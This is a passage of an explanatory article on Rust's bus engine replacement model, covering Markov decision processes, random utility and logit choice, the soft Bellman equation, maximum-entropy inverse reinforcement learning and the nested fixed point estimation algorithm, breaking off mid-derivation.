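# Rust's bus engine replacement model, dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

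## Sequential decisions, random utility and inference from choices

Dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are methods for inferring what a decision maker wants from a record of their choices. Both deal with people who choose repeatedly from a short list of actions, where each choice affects the situation they face next, such as a maintenance manager deciding every month whether to replace a bus engine or a taxi driver picking a road at every junction. Dynamic discrete choice comes from economics, and its best-known early example is John Rust's 1987 study of one such manager, Harold Zurcher. Machine-learning researchers developed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning from 2008 on, largely to train machines by example, and arrived at the same equations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), co-written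 by the same Rust, surveys both literatures.

The methods build on two older ideas. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, describes how someone who looks ahead should choose. The random utility model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed around 1970, explains why such a person can make different choices in situations that look the same to an observer.

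### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

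With a discount factor $\beta$, a reward $t$ periods away counts only $\beta^t$ as much as the same reward today. A reward loses half its weight in six to seven periods when $\beta = 0.9$, and in about 69 when $\beta = 0.99$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the "effective horizon", $1/(1-\beta)$, as a rough measure of how far ahead the future matters. The effective horizon is 10 periods when $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 when $\beta = 0.99$.

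A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability in every state on a single action. The value $V(s)$ of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that someone can expect who starts in state $s$ and follows the policy. The choice value $Q(s,a)$ is the same sum for someone who takes action $a$ now, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy from the next period on:

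$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

From here on, $V$ and $Q$ without further label refer to the best policy.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes a three-state example that illustrates how these quantities are related. From a starting state, the decision maker moves either to a good state, with a reward of 1, or to a bad state, with no reward. Both lead back to the start. The choice of action matters only at the start, where one action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the first action is better. Always taking it gives a value of 3.79 at the start, while always taking the worse action gives 0.95. Taking the worse action once and the better one from then on gives 3.25, which is the $Q$ of the worse action. This is close to 3.79 because only the first choice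 is different.

### The Bellman equation

The value of the best policy satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') \Big].$$

In words, the most a person can expect from today on is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state, under the action that makes this total largest. $V$ appears on both sides, so it is not obvious that the equation has a solution, or that it has only one.

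The equation for $V$ has exactly one solution. Its right-hand side defines an operation that turns any guess at $V$ into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, then for a given state and action the rewards cancel, the averages over next states differ by at most $d$, and discounting reduces this to $\beta d$. Picking the best action cannot widen the gap, because the maximum of a list never changes by more than the entry that changes most. Each application therefore reduces the largest gap to at most $\beta$ times its previous size, which makes the operation a contraction. The operation leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which contradicts the shrinking. A solution exists because repeating the operation from any starting guess produces a sequence that converges, and its limit solves the equation.

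The gap here must be measured as the largest gap in any single state. Rawat and Rust state the result for Euclidean distance, for which it can fail. If two states both lead to the first of them, an error of $d$ in the first state's value becomes an error of $0.9d$ in both, and the Euclidean distance grows from $d$ to about $1.27d$.

By the same argument, cutting any initial error to a thousandth of its size takes at most 66 rounds when $\beta = 0.9$ and at most 688 when $\beta = 0.99$. The difference hardly matters for a single problem, but it does matter when an economist has to solve the equation again for every trial set of costs.

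Once $V$ is known, the best policy is to take the action with the largest $Q(s,a)$ in each state. Randomising between actions cannot improve on this, because it earns a weighted average of their $Q$ values, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. In the three-state example, the value rises linearly from 0.95 to 3.79 as the probability of taking the better action rises from 0 to 1. Randomising is harmless only between actions that tie for the largest $Q$ value. Grand-Clément proves the stronger result that even a policy based on the entire history of past states and actions cannot beat the best deterministic one.

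This theory is hard to fit to data. It implies that a person always does the same thing in the same state, and that people with the same rewards act alike. Real records don't show this consistency. If a record contains two different actions in one state, the model assigns the whole record a probability of zero, unless the rewards produce an exact tie.

### Random utility

McFadden had met the same difficulty in modelling a single choice from a list, with no future to consider. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) developed a model for such choices. Psychologists, notably Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, already had formulas for choice probabilities, but they treated the individual's choice as itself random. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper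 for the two economists' shared Nobel prize, McFadden instead assumed that the person chooses deterministically and that the randomness reflects a "lack of information on the part of the analyst".

Suppose option $a$ is worth $r(a) + \varepsilon(a)$ to a person choosing how to travel. The first part, $r(a)$, depends on things an observer can record, such as fare and travel time. The taste shock $\varepsilon(a)$ covers everything else that matters to this person on this day, such as a heavy bag or a dislike of crowded platforms. The person knows both parts and takes the option with the largest total. The observer knows the distribution of the shocks but not their values, and so can only assign each option a probability.

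The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent across options and follow the type I extreme value distribution, or Gumbel distribution:

$$\Pr(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-x/\sigma-\gamma}\big),$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant, which sets the average shock to zero, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the shocks. Their standard deviation is about $1.28\sigma$. There is no deep psychological reason for this choice of distribution. Its great convenience is that the largest of several Gumbel variables with the same scale is again a Gumbel variable, and two formulas follow from this, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves in a few lines.

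The log-sum formula gives the expected value of the best option. The best total lies below $x$ only if every option's total does, so the probabilities multiply and the inner exponentials add up:

$$\Pr\big(\max_a [r(a)+\varepsilon(a)] \le x\big) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-x/\sigma-\gamma}\sum_a e^{r(a)/\sigma}\Big) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-L)/\sigma-\gamma}\big),$$

$$L = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{r(a)/\sigma}.$$

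This is the original distribution moved up by $L$. Since the original has mean zero, $L$ is the expected value of the best option.

The logit formula gives the probability of each choice. The neatest route is that of Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, who pits option $a$ against the best of all its rivals. By the result just derived, the best rival is a Gumbel variable too, centred on the log-sum of the rivals' visible parts, so a contest among many options reduces to a contest between two. The difference of two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale has a known distribution, the logistic, and substituting the rivals' log-sum into it yields

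$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\sigma}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\sigma}}.$$

Machine-learning researchers call the same expression the softmax rule. (Readers who go to the originals should know that the Academy's paper and Bierlaire both use a scale parameter that is the inverse of this $\sigma$. In the Academy's case it even has the same letter.)

Suppose the visible parts of a commuter's utility are 2 for the car, 1 for the bus and 0 for the train, with $\sigma = 1$. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so an observer should expect the car on 66.5% of days, the bus on 24.5% and the train on 9.0%. The log-sum is $\log 11.11 = 2.41$. This is higher than the car's visible part of 2 because the commuter takes the bus or the train only on days when the shocks make it the better option. If $\sigma$ is halved to 0.5, the shares become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the log-sum falls to 2.07.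 As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the car's share approaches 100%.

McFadden tested the approach on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) while it was still under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers, estimated a model of their choices and forecast how many would use the new trains. They interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. McFadden later reported in ACCESS Magazine that BART carried 6.2% of work trips, compared with 6.3% forecast by the choice model and about 15% in the official forecast.

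The result is impressive, but McFadden immediately added that the team had to some extent been "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus once BART opened. Presumably errors like these partly offset each other in the total. A forecast can therefore be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point even when parts of the utility function behind it are wrong.

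### From choices back to objectives

So far the reward was given and the formulas produced behaviour. Inference runs the other way. The logit formula implies that

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a)}{\Pr(b)} = \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\sigma},$$

so if 60 of 100 similar commuters drive, 30 take the bus and 10 the train, the car is visibly worth $0.69\sigma$ more than the bus, and the bus $1.10\sigma$ more than the train. The shares reveal nothing about whether commuting by any of these means is a pleasure or a misery, since adding the same amount to all three rewards leaves every share where it was. They do not reveal $\sigma$ separately either.

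In practice, the visible part depends on recorded attributes, such as minutes and fares, and the analyst wants to estimate the weight on each. The standard method is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameter values that maximize the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the choices in the data. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the logarithm of the likelihood is strictly concave for the static logit model with rewards that are linear in the parameters. Any local maximum is therefore the global maximum, so a program that keeps increasing the likelihood will find the best estimate.

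In 1987, Rust extended the taste shocks to decisions with future consequences. The choice value $Q(s,a)$ replaces $r(a)$, and a log-sum replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, giving what machine-learning researchers call the soft Bellman equation. Zurcher can then follow a deterministic rule based on what he knows about each bus and still look unpredictable to an economist who sees only the odometer.

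The entropy of a policy in a state, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, measures how spread out its choices are. It is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. Reinforcement learning algorithms search for a good policy by trial and error, using the rewards and new states that follow each action, without starting from an accurate model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour, usually an expert's, and tries to infer the reward that would explain it.

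For the commuter, the visible part of the chosen option's utility averages 1.58, and the log-sum is 2.41. The difference of 0.83 is the average shock that comes with the chosen option, and it equals the entropy of the three shares. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses this equality and derives the logit formula from entropy, without hidden shocks.

An estimated reward is useful for predicting how people will behave when circumstances change. If circumstances stay the same, it is enough to tabulate what people did in each state and predict that they will do the same again, without assuming that they were pursuing anything. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that researchers cannot see the effect of a lower one directly in past data, so Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated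 what Danish households want from their cars and simulated the alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Roboticists infer rewards for a different reason. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but people can demonstrate both, and a robot with a reward inferred from the demonstrations could practise in kitchens the demonstrators never saw.

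In both uses, the reward must remain valid outside the setting that produced the data. The common problem in the bus garage, the taxi routes and the other cases that follow is what an observer can learn about a person's objective from their actions.

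## Harold Zurcher's bus engines: the replacement model

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at Madison Metro, the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine and continue ordinary maintenance or replace it with one that the company's machine shop had rebuilt. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) modelled this decision and inferred Zurcher's costs from his choices. A replacement cost roughly $7,500 to $9,500 in parts and labour. Waiting postponed that expense but risked a breakdown on the road, which would mean a tow, a repair and stranded passengers.

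Rust conceded that "few people are likely to take particular interest in Harold Zurcher", but the case was attractive because one person made all the decisions about one kind of asset. Data from many firms would mix the preferences of many managers. Zurcher also had over 20 years of practice and a job to keep, unlike laboratory subjects, who have little time to learn and little to lose.

Operations researchers had long assumed a set of costs and derived the best replacement rule from them. Rust remarks in a footnote that his article "can be viewed as solving the 'inverse' problem", since it starts from the decisions and infers the costs that would make them optimal. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whom Rawat and Rust credit with introducing inverse reinforcement learning, published their paper on it 13 years after Rust's article.

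### The records

Zurcher gave Rust the maintenance records of 162 buses. The records run from December 1974, or from the date of purchase for buses bought later, to May 1985, and contain monthly odometer readings and a repair diary for each bus. Zurcher replaced 124 engines in this period, on average after 68 months and 216,000 miles.

Rust estimated his model on 104 of these buses, the company's most recent purchases. He had replacement costs for them, and the company used the buses within each group about equally hard. It had moved many of its older buses to charter work and quiet routes, which reduces wear on their engines. The model doesn't account for such decisions because it treats the miles a bus covers as outside Zurcher's control.

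Nineteen of the 104 buses were so new that none had needed another engine. The other 85 were General Motors (GMC) buses of two ages:

| | 1979 buses (48) | 1975 buses (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Engines replaced | 27 | 33 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |
| Lowest and highest mileage at replacement | 124,800 and 273,400 | 121,300 and 387,300 |
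| Buses still on their first engine in May 1985 | 21 | 5 |
| Lowest and highest mileage of those buses | 199,626 and 280,802 | 310,910 and 352,450 |

Engines for the newer buses cost about a quarter more, yet Zurcher replaced them nearly 58,000 miles sooner. Part of this gap must arise because the records stop in May 1985. By then no newer bus had gone further than about 281,000 miles on one engine, so replacements at higher mileages had not had time to happen. Rust suspected that running costs also rose faster on the newer buses, but settling that question required an estimate of Zurcher's costs.

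An odometer keeps counting when the engine is replaced, so the analyst has to subtract the reading at the last replacement to get the mileage on the current engine. If a bus got its engine at 310,300 miles and the odometer now reads 320,500, the engine has run 10,200 miles. Rust then sorted these mileages into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, redid this step and found a small error in the code, which counted one bin too many in the months when an engine was replaced. The error affected 60 of the 8,156 monthly observations, one for each replacement, and correcting it barely changes the results.

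### Costs and regeneration

The visible state is $x$, the mileage since the last replacement. The operating cost $c(x)$ is what Zurcher expects to spend in a month on a bus with $x$ miles on its engine. It covers maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus the probability of a breakdown times the cost of one, including the goodwill of passengers who have to wait at the roadside. Rust had neither monthly maintenance bills nor a record of breakdowns, so he could not separate these parts and estimated only their sum. The replacement cost $RC$ is the price of the new engine less the scrap value of the old one. The visible part of the reward is then

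$$r(x,\text{keep}) = -c(x), \qquad r(x,\text{replace}) = -RC - c(0).$$

If Zurcher keeps the engine, next month's state is $x$ plus the miles the bus covers in between. If he replaces it, the count restarts from zero. Rust calls this regeneration: once a bus has a new engine, its past no longer matters. In the transition matrices that Iskhakov writes out for students, every row for replacement is a copy of the first row for keeping. It follows that

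$$Q(x,\text{replace}) = Q(0,\text{keep}) - RC.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so the value of replacing the engine is the same at every mileage. The value of keeping it falls as mileage rises.

### The threshold model

Rust's first version of the model has no taste shocks, and it assumes that monthly mileage follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$. Zurcher's best policy is then to replace the engine as soon as its mileage passes a threshold $\bar x$, which solves

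$$(1-\beta)\,RC = \int_0^{\bar x}\Big[1-\beta e^{-\lambda(1-\beta)y}\Big]\,c'(y)\,dy.$$

This formula is possible because the exponential distribution is memoryless. The distance by which a bus eventually overshoots the threshold has the same distribution no matter how far below the threshold the bus starts.

When $\beta = 0$, the equation reduces to $RC = c(\bar x) - c(0)$. A manager who ignores the future waits until a month with the old engine costs $RC$ more than a month with a new one. Suppose operating costs rise by $1 a month for every 1,000 miles on the engine, a replacement costs $8,000, and buses average 3,000 miles a month. This manager would replace the engine at 8 million miles. With $\beta = 0.9999$, a value Rust uses later, the threshold falls to about 216,000 miles, because the manager also counts what a new engine saves in later months.

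The formula gave Rust a closed-form likelihood function, but he had "serious reservations" about using it. An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, but in the Madison records the standard deviation of monthly mileage was less than a third of the mean. With a more realistic distribution, such as the lognormal, the threshold has no closed form.

A computer could deal with that problem by finding the threshold numerically, but a threshold also conflicts with Zurcher's records. It implies that the probability of replacement is 0 up to $\bar x$ and 1 beyond it, whereas his replacements ranged from about 82,400 to 387,300 miles. The two extremes come from different types of bus, so different thresholds could explain some of that range. But the 1975 buses had the same engine and nearly the same use, and Zurcher replaced one of their engines at 121,300 miles while he left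 five others in place beyond 310,000. No single threshold is consistent with both, so the model gives these records a likelihood of zero whatever the costs are.

### Shocks that Zurcher sees

The usual remedy was to solve for the optimal rule $f(x)$ and then write the observed action as $a = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random error. Rust objects that this is internally inconsistent. The economist derives $f$ assuming that Zurcher always takes the best action, then fits the data assuming that he sometimes takes another one at random. With only two actions, a non-zero error means that he made the wrong choice. A manager who knew that he made such errors would plan for them, and $f$ would no longer be his best rule.

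Rust instead assumes that Zurcher knew more than the odometer shows. The shocks are part of the state, and Zurcher observes them before he chooses. A large negative shock to keeping the engine could be a failed component that sends the bus into the shop, while a positive one could be a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. A negative shock to replacing it could mean that every service bay is full or that no rebuilt engine is ready, and a positive one that bays are empty and engines are in stock. Zurcher can therefore decide differently for two buses with the same mileage and still make the best choice for each bus that month.

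This interpretation of the error term changes the value of keeping an engine. Zurcher knows that later months will bring their own shocks, so he can keep a worn engine running until a month when a rebuilt one is on the shelf and a bay is free. Today's $Q(x,\text{keep})$ should include the value of being able to wait for such a month. An error added after solving the model would leave that value out.

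When the service bays are full, every bus that needs an engine is affected, but the model treats the shocks to different buses as independent. A referee pointed out this weakness to Rust, who accepted the point but judged it minor. A model of the whole garage would have needed more data than he had.

### From the full problem to the soft Bellman equation

The full state is now a pair $(s,\varepsilon)$. The observer sees $s$, which for the buses is the mileage $x$. Only the agent sees $\varepsilon$, a list with one shock for each action. If $R(s,\varepsilon,a)$ is the complete reward, the Bellman equation is

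$$V(s,\varepsilon) = \max_a\Big[R(s,\varepsilon,a) + \beta\,E\big[V(s',\varepsilon')\,\big|\,s,\varepsilon,a\big]\Big].$$

The model is of little practical use in this form. The shocks can take a continuum of values, and even a crude grid of 20 values for each of two shocks would turn 90 mileage states into 36,000. To calculate choice probabilities, an economist would also have to average over shocks that are inputs to an unknown function. Three assumptions remove these difficulties.

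**Additive shocks.** The reward is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, a visible part plus a shock, so each month's reward has the same form as the utility of McFadden's commuter. However, the expected value of the next state can still depend on today's shocks in a complicated way.

**Conditional independence.** The transition probabilities factor as

$$p(s',\varepsilon'|s,\varepsilon,a) = g(\varepsilon'|s')\,p(s'|s,a).$$

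The next visible state depends on the current one and on the action, but not on the current shocks. The new shocks then depend only on the new visible state. Write $V(s)$ for the average of $V(s,\varepsilon)$ over the shocks, which is what the agent can expect in state $s$ just before seeing them. Taking the average over $\varepsilon'$ first gives

$$E\big[V(s',\varepsilon')\,\big|\,s,\varepsilon,a\big] = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

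Today's shocks have dropped out of the future. They affect the agent only through today's reward, so the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,\varepsilon) = \max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

The dynamic problem now looks like a single choice from a list.

Conditional independence is a strong assumption for a bus garage. An engine that leaks oil in March will probably leak in April too, and the mileage will not show it. Under Rust's assumption, what Zurcher knows in March beyond the odometer reading does not help predict what he will find in April. Rust tested the assumption on his data, with mixed results. Rawat and Rust describe it as restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience.

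**Extreme value distribution.** The shocks are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and scale $\sigma$. Averaging both sides of $V(s,\varepsilon) = \max_a[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)]$ over them would normally require numerical integration in every state. With Gumbel shocks, the log-sum formula gives the answer directly, $V(s) = \sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. Substituting for $Q$ yields the soft Bellman equation:

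$$V(s) = \sigma\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')}{\sigma}\right).$$

The only unknowns are the values of the visible states, 90 numbers in the case of the buses. (Rust writes the equation in terms of the expected value of next month's state and sets $\sigma = 1$, so that he measures all costs in units of the shock scale.) Thanks to regeneration, the bus version needs only the value of keeping the engine at each mileage:

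$$V(x) = \sigma\log\Big(e^{Q(x,\text{keep})/\sigma}+e^{[Q(0,\text{keep})-RC]/\sigma}\Big).$$

Like the ordinary Bellman equation, the soft one has exactly one solution, because its right-hand side is a contraction. The only new step in the proof, which Kang spells out, is to show that the log-sum, like the maximum, changes by at most $d$ when the $Q$ values change by at most $d$. Each exponential changes by a factor of at most $e^{d/\sigma}$, so their sum does too, and taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\sigma$ gives a change of at most $d$.

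This contraction works on the visible states alone, which matters because the standard theorem about contractions covers only bounded functions. Gumbel shocks have no upper limit, so $V(s,\varepsilon)$ has none either. Rust (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, a working paper that contains the proofs behind the bus article, avoids the problem by averaging over the shocks first, since the averages are bounded.

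### Choice probabilities

Once $Q$ is known, the agent compares $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$ across the actions, which is exactly the contest behind the logit formula. An observer who sees only $s$ should therefore expect action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\sigma}}.$$

For the buses this becomes

$$\pi(\text{replace}|x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\big[Q(x,\text{keep})-Q(0,\text{keep})+RC\big]/\sigma\big)}.$$

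The difference $Q(0,\text{keep})-Q(x,\text{keep})$ is the benefit of having a new engine instead of one with $x$ miles on it. When this benefit equals $RC$, the probability of replacement is one half. At lower mileages the probability is smaller but never zero, so the model no longer assigns zero probability to any record.

A smooth probability also explains why replacements are so spread out. Suppose each engine had a 2% chance of being replaced every month after it passed 150,000 miles. Half of these engines would still be in service 34 months later, when a typical bus would have covered another 100,000 miles.

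Zurcher replaced 60 engines in 8,156 monthly observations, or 0.74%. If mileage played no part, this rate would imply, under the logit formula, a gap of $4.9\sigma$ between the values of keeping and replacing an engine, and he would replace one only in months when the shocks were large enough to close that gap. Mileage narrows the gap for a worn engine, but the exact month of a replacement still depends largely on factors other than mileage.

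Adding shocks also lets an economist learn about several parameters of the cost function at once. In the threshold model, the replacement data determine only one number, $\bar x$, from which an economist can recover at most one parameter. With shocks, the probability of replacement can rise with mileage in many different ways, and how it rises depends on several parameters.

### The likelihood of a bus's history

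To estimate the costs, Rust needs the probability of each bus's complete record of mileages and decisions. Given the first month's state and action, it is

$$L = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Any joint probability can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, but in general each of these would depend on the bus's entire past. Under conditional independence, last month's shocks affect this month's mileage only through last month's decision, so last month's mileage and decision are enough to predict it. This month's shocks depend on the past only through the current mileage, so that mileage is enough to predict this month's decision.

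Take a 1975 bus that is in the 40th mileage bin in March, when Zurcher keeps the engine. In April it is still in that bin and he keeps the engine again. By May it has moved up to the 41st and he replaces it. In about 39% of months, buses of this group stay in the same bin, and in about 60% they move up by one. Given what happened in March, the probability of the record is

$$0.39\times\pi(\text{keep}|40)\times 0.60\times\pi(\text{replace}|41).$$

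An economist can first estimate the mileage probabilities by counting, without modeling Zurcher's preferences. His costs enter the model only through the choice probabilities, so the economist can hold the mileage probabilities fixed while searching for the costs. This removes several parameters from the harder search, although the two steps are not completely separate because the choice probabilities also depend on the mileage Zurcher expects.

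Without conditional independence, the record would not split up this way. If Zurcher kept an engine for a long time at high mileage, that would be evidence that he knew it was in good condition, which would change the odds of his keeping it the next month. The economist would have to average over all the sequences of hidden conditions that could have produced the record, which for a 1975 bus could be up to 118 months long.

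### Static choice and other dynamic problems

McFadden's logit is the special case in which choices have no effect on the future. If $p(s'|s,a)$ is the same for every action, so is the expected future value, which then cancels from the logit formula and leaves only the rewards $r(s,a)$. A commuter who drives today does not change tomorrow's fares, so the best choice is whatever is most attractive today. Zurcher, however, replaces an engine mainly because of the effect on the future. The dynamic model uses the same logit formula but adds the expected future value of each action to its reward.

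The derivation does not depend on buses. The state can be any list of things the observer records, and the actions can be any finite list, which may vary from state to state. Economists had already estimated dynamic models of when European firms let their patents lapse, how people choose occupations, and when Malaysian women have children. According to Rust, each of these studies used a method made for its own problem. The 1985 paper covers a class of problems, including some that seem to fall outside it. A problem in which decisions stop at a known date fits if the state includes the date, and one in which people learn as they go fits if the state includes their current beliefs. The bus problem became a standard test case for new estimators, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses a version with many more state variables.

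The three assumptions are not equally essential. For the future value to be free of today's shocks, it is enough that these shocks do not affect the next state or the next shocks. The next shocks may still depend on today's state and action. The extreme value distribution can go altogether. Let $G$ be the average value of the best option for some other shock distribution, as a function of the $Q$ values. Then $V(s) = G(Q(s,\cdot))$ replaces the log-sum, the equation for $V$ is still a contraction, and the choice probabilities are the derivatives

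$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\partial G}{\partial Q(s,a)}.$$

If one option's payoff rises by a small amount, the average payoff rises by that amount times the share of the time the agent picks that option. The commuter who drives on 66.5% of days gains 0.00665 on average when the payoff from driving rises by 0.01. Differentiating the log-sum therefore gives the logit formula. Normally distributed shocks would give a probit model instead, but $G$ then generally has no closed form, so a computer has to approximate it in every state for each set of costs the economist tries.

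## The nested fixed point algorithm and its faster rivals

The values $V$ behind Zurcher's choice probabilities have no formula, so an economist must solve the soft Bellman equation at each trial set of costs before computing the likelihood there. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, or NFXP, solves the equation again for every set it tries. Rust explains in his software description, *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, that the name comes from computing the fixed point "as a subroutine nested within" an ordinary likelihood maximisation.

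Economists have since found several ways to avoid solving the model repeatedly. These methods differ in speed, in precision on small samples and in the size of model they can handle. They all estimate the same costs in the same model, so using a faster method does not affect whether those costs describe what Zurcher wanted.

### The algorithm step by step

Applied to the buses, NFXP works as follows.

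1. Sort mileage into the 90 bins of 5,000 miles, so that each month a bus stays in its bin, moves up by one or moves up by two.
2. Estimate the probabilities of these three movements by counting. For the 67 newer buses they are about 30%, 69% and 1%.
3. Choose trial values for the replacement cost and the operating cost parameters, and solve the soft Bellman equation for the 90 values $V(x)$. This is the inner loop.
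4. Calculate the probability of replacement in each bin, add up the logarithms of the probabilities of what Zurcher actually did, and work out the gradient, which is the rate at which this sum changes with each cost parameter.
5. Use the gradient to pick better costs and return to step 3, until no change improves the fit. This is the outer loop.
6. Starting from these estimates, maximise the full likelihood over the costs and the mileage probabilities together.

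The last step is included because steps 3 to 5 treat the mileage probabilities as known, although they are estimates. For the buses, Rust found that the full likelihood gave nearly the same estimates and standard errors as the earlier steps.

Step 5 needs some care because the log-likelihood of a dynamic model, unlike that of McFadden's static logit, need not be concave. Where it isn't, Newton's method can step downhill. NFXP usually uses the BHHH method, which Berndt, Hall, Hall and Hausman published in 1974. It replaces the matrix of second derivatives with a sum of products of first derivatives, with one product for each observation. A small enough step then always leads uphill, and the method doesn't require second derivatives of $V$.

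### Why the inner loop can be slow

The obvious way to solve the soft Bellman equation is successive approximation, which applies the equation's right-hand side repeatedly to a guess at $V$. But with $\beta = 0.9999$, the contraction guarantees only a 0.01 per cent reduction in the error per round, and cutting the error to a thousandth of its initial size can take about 69,000 rounds.

Slides by Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015) for *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models* include the log of such a run on the bus problem. After 10,000 rounds, the change from one guess to the next had fallen only from 0.243 to 0.082. After then taking a single step of a different method, Newton–Kantorovich iteration, they found that the equation held to within about $10^{-12}$.

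The reason is that the error left after the early rounds is almost the same in every state. If a guess is too high by $k$ everywhere, the next guess is too high by $\beta k$ everywhere, so each round barely reduces the error. But adding a constant to $V$ raises the value of keeping an engine and the value of replacing it by the same amount, so it does not change the choice probabilities. Almost all of those 10,000 rounds therefore went toward correcting a constant that does not affect the likelihood.

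Newton–Kantorovich iteration is Newton's method for finding the zero of a function, applied to a whole list of values at once. Write $\Gamma(V)$ for the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. The aim is to make $V - \Gamma(V)$ zero, and each step replaces the current guess by

$$V_{\text{new}} = V - (I-\beta P_\pi)^{-1}\big[V-\Gamma(V)\big], \qquad P_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

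Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $P_\pi$ is the state transition matrix under the choice probabilities implied by the current guess. If the guess is too high by $k$ everywhere, the bracket equals $(1-\beta)k$ in every state. Each row of $P_\pi$ sums to one, so multiplying a constant vector by the inverse matrix divides it by $1-\beta$. The correction is therefore exactly $k$, and one step removes the error for any discount factor.

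Other kinds of error also shrink fast, because each Newton step roughly squares the error near the solution. Iskhakov and colleagues report a second run in which two rounds of successive approximation and four Newton steps were enough. The Newton errors were about 0.01, 0.0004, 0.0000008 and $4\times10^{-12}$. The whole calculation took 0.003 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the 10,000 rounds.

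This speed is guaranteed only near the solution, so Rust's program begins with successive approximation and then switches. It switches when each change is close to $\beta$ times the last one, which means that the remaining error is nearly constant across states.

Newton's method also has an economic interpretation. Ronald Howard's policy iteration, from 1960, alternates between two steps. The first calculates the value of following the current choice probabilities forever, and the second uses those values to update the probabilities. With taste shocks, the first step solves

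$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)-\sigma\log\pi(a|s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big],$$

and the second is the softmax rule. As Rawat and Rust point out, this is the same calculation as Newton's method.

The term $-\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$ is the average shock to action $a$ in the months when the agent chooses it. With Gumbel shocks, the sum of $Q(s,a)$ and the chosen action's shock averages $V(s)$ whichever action the agent chooses. The shock therefore averages $V(s)-Q(s,a)$, which equals $-\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$ by the logit formula. This average is larger for actions the agent rarely chooses, because it takes a large shock to make them the best choice.

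Policy iteration becomes slow when there are many states, because its first step solves a system with as many equations as there are states. With standard methods the work grows with the cube of that number, so ten times as many states means a thousand times as much work. A system with 90 mileage bins is still easy to solve.

### Gradients from the same matrix

The outer loop needs to know how $V$ responds to each cost parameter. One could solve the model again with slightly different costs, but the implicit function theorem makes this unnecessary. The solution satisfies $V=\Gamma(V)$ at every value of a parameter $\theta$. Differentiating both sides, and remembering that $V$ itself changes with $\theta$, gives

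$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}=(I-\beta P_\pi)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial\Gamma}{\partial\theta},$$

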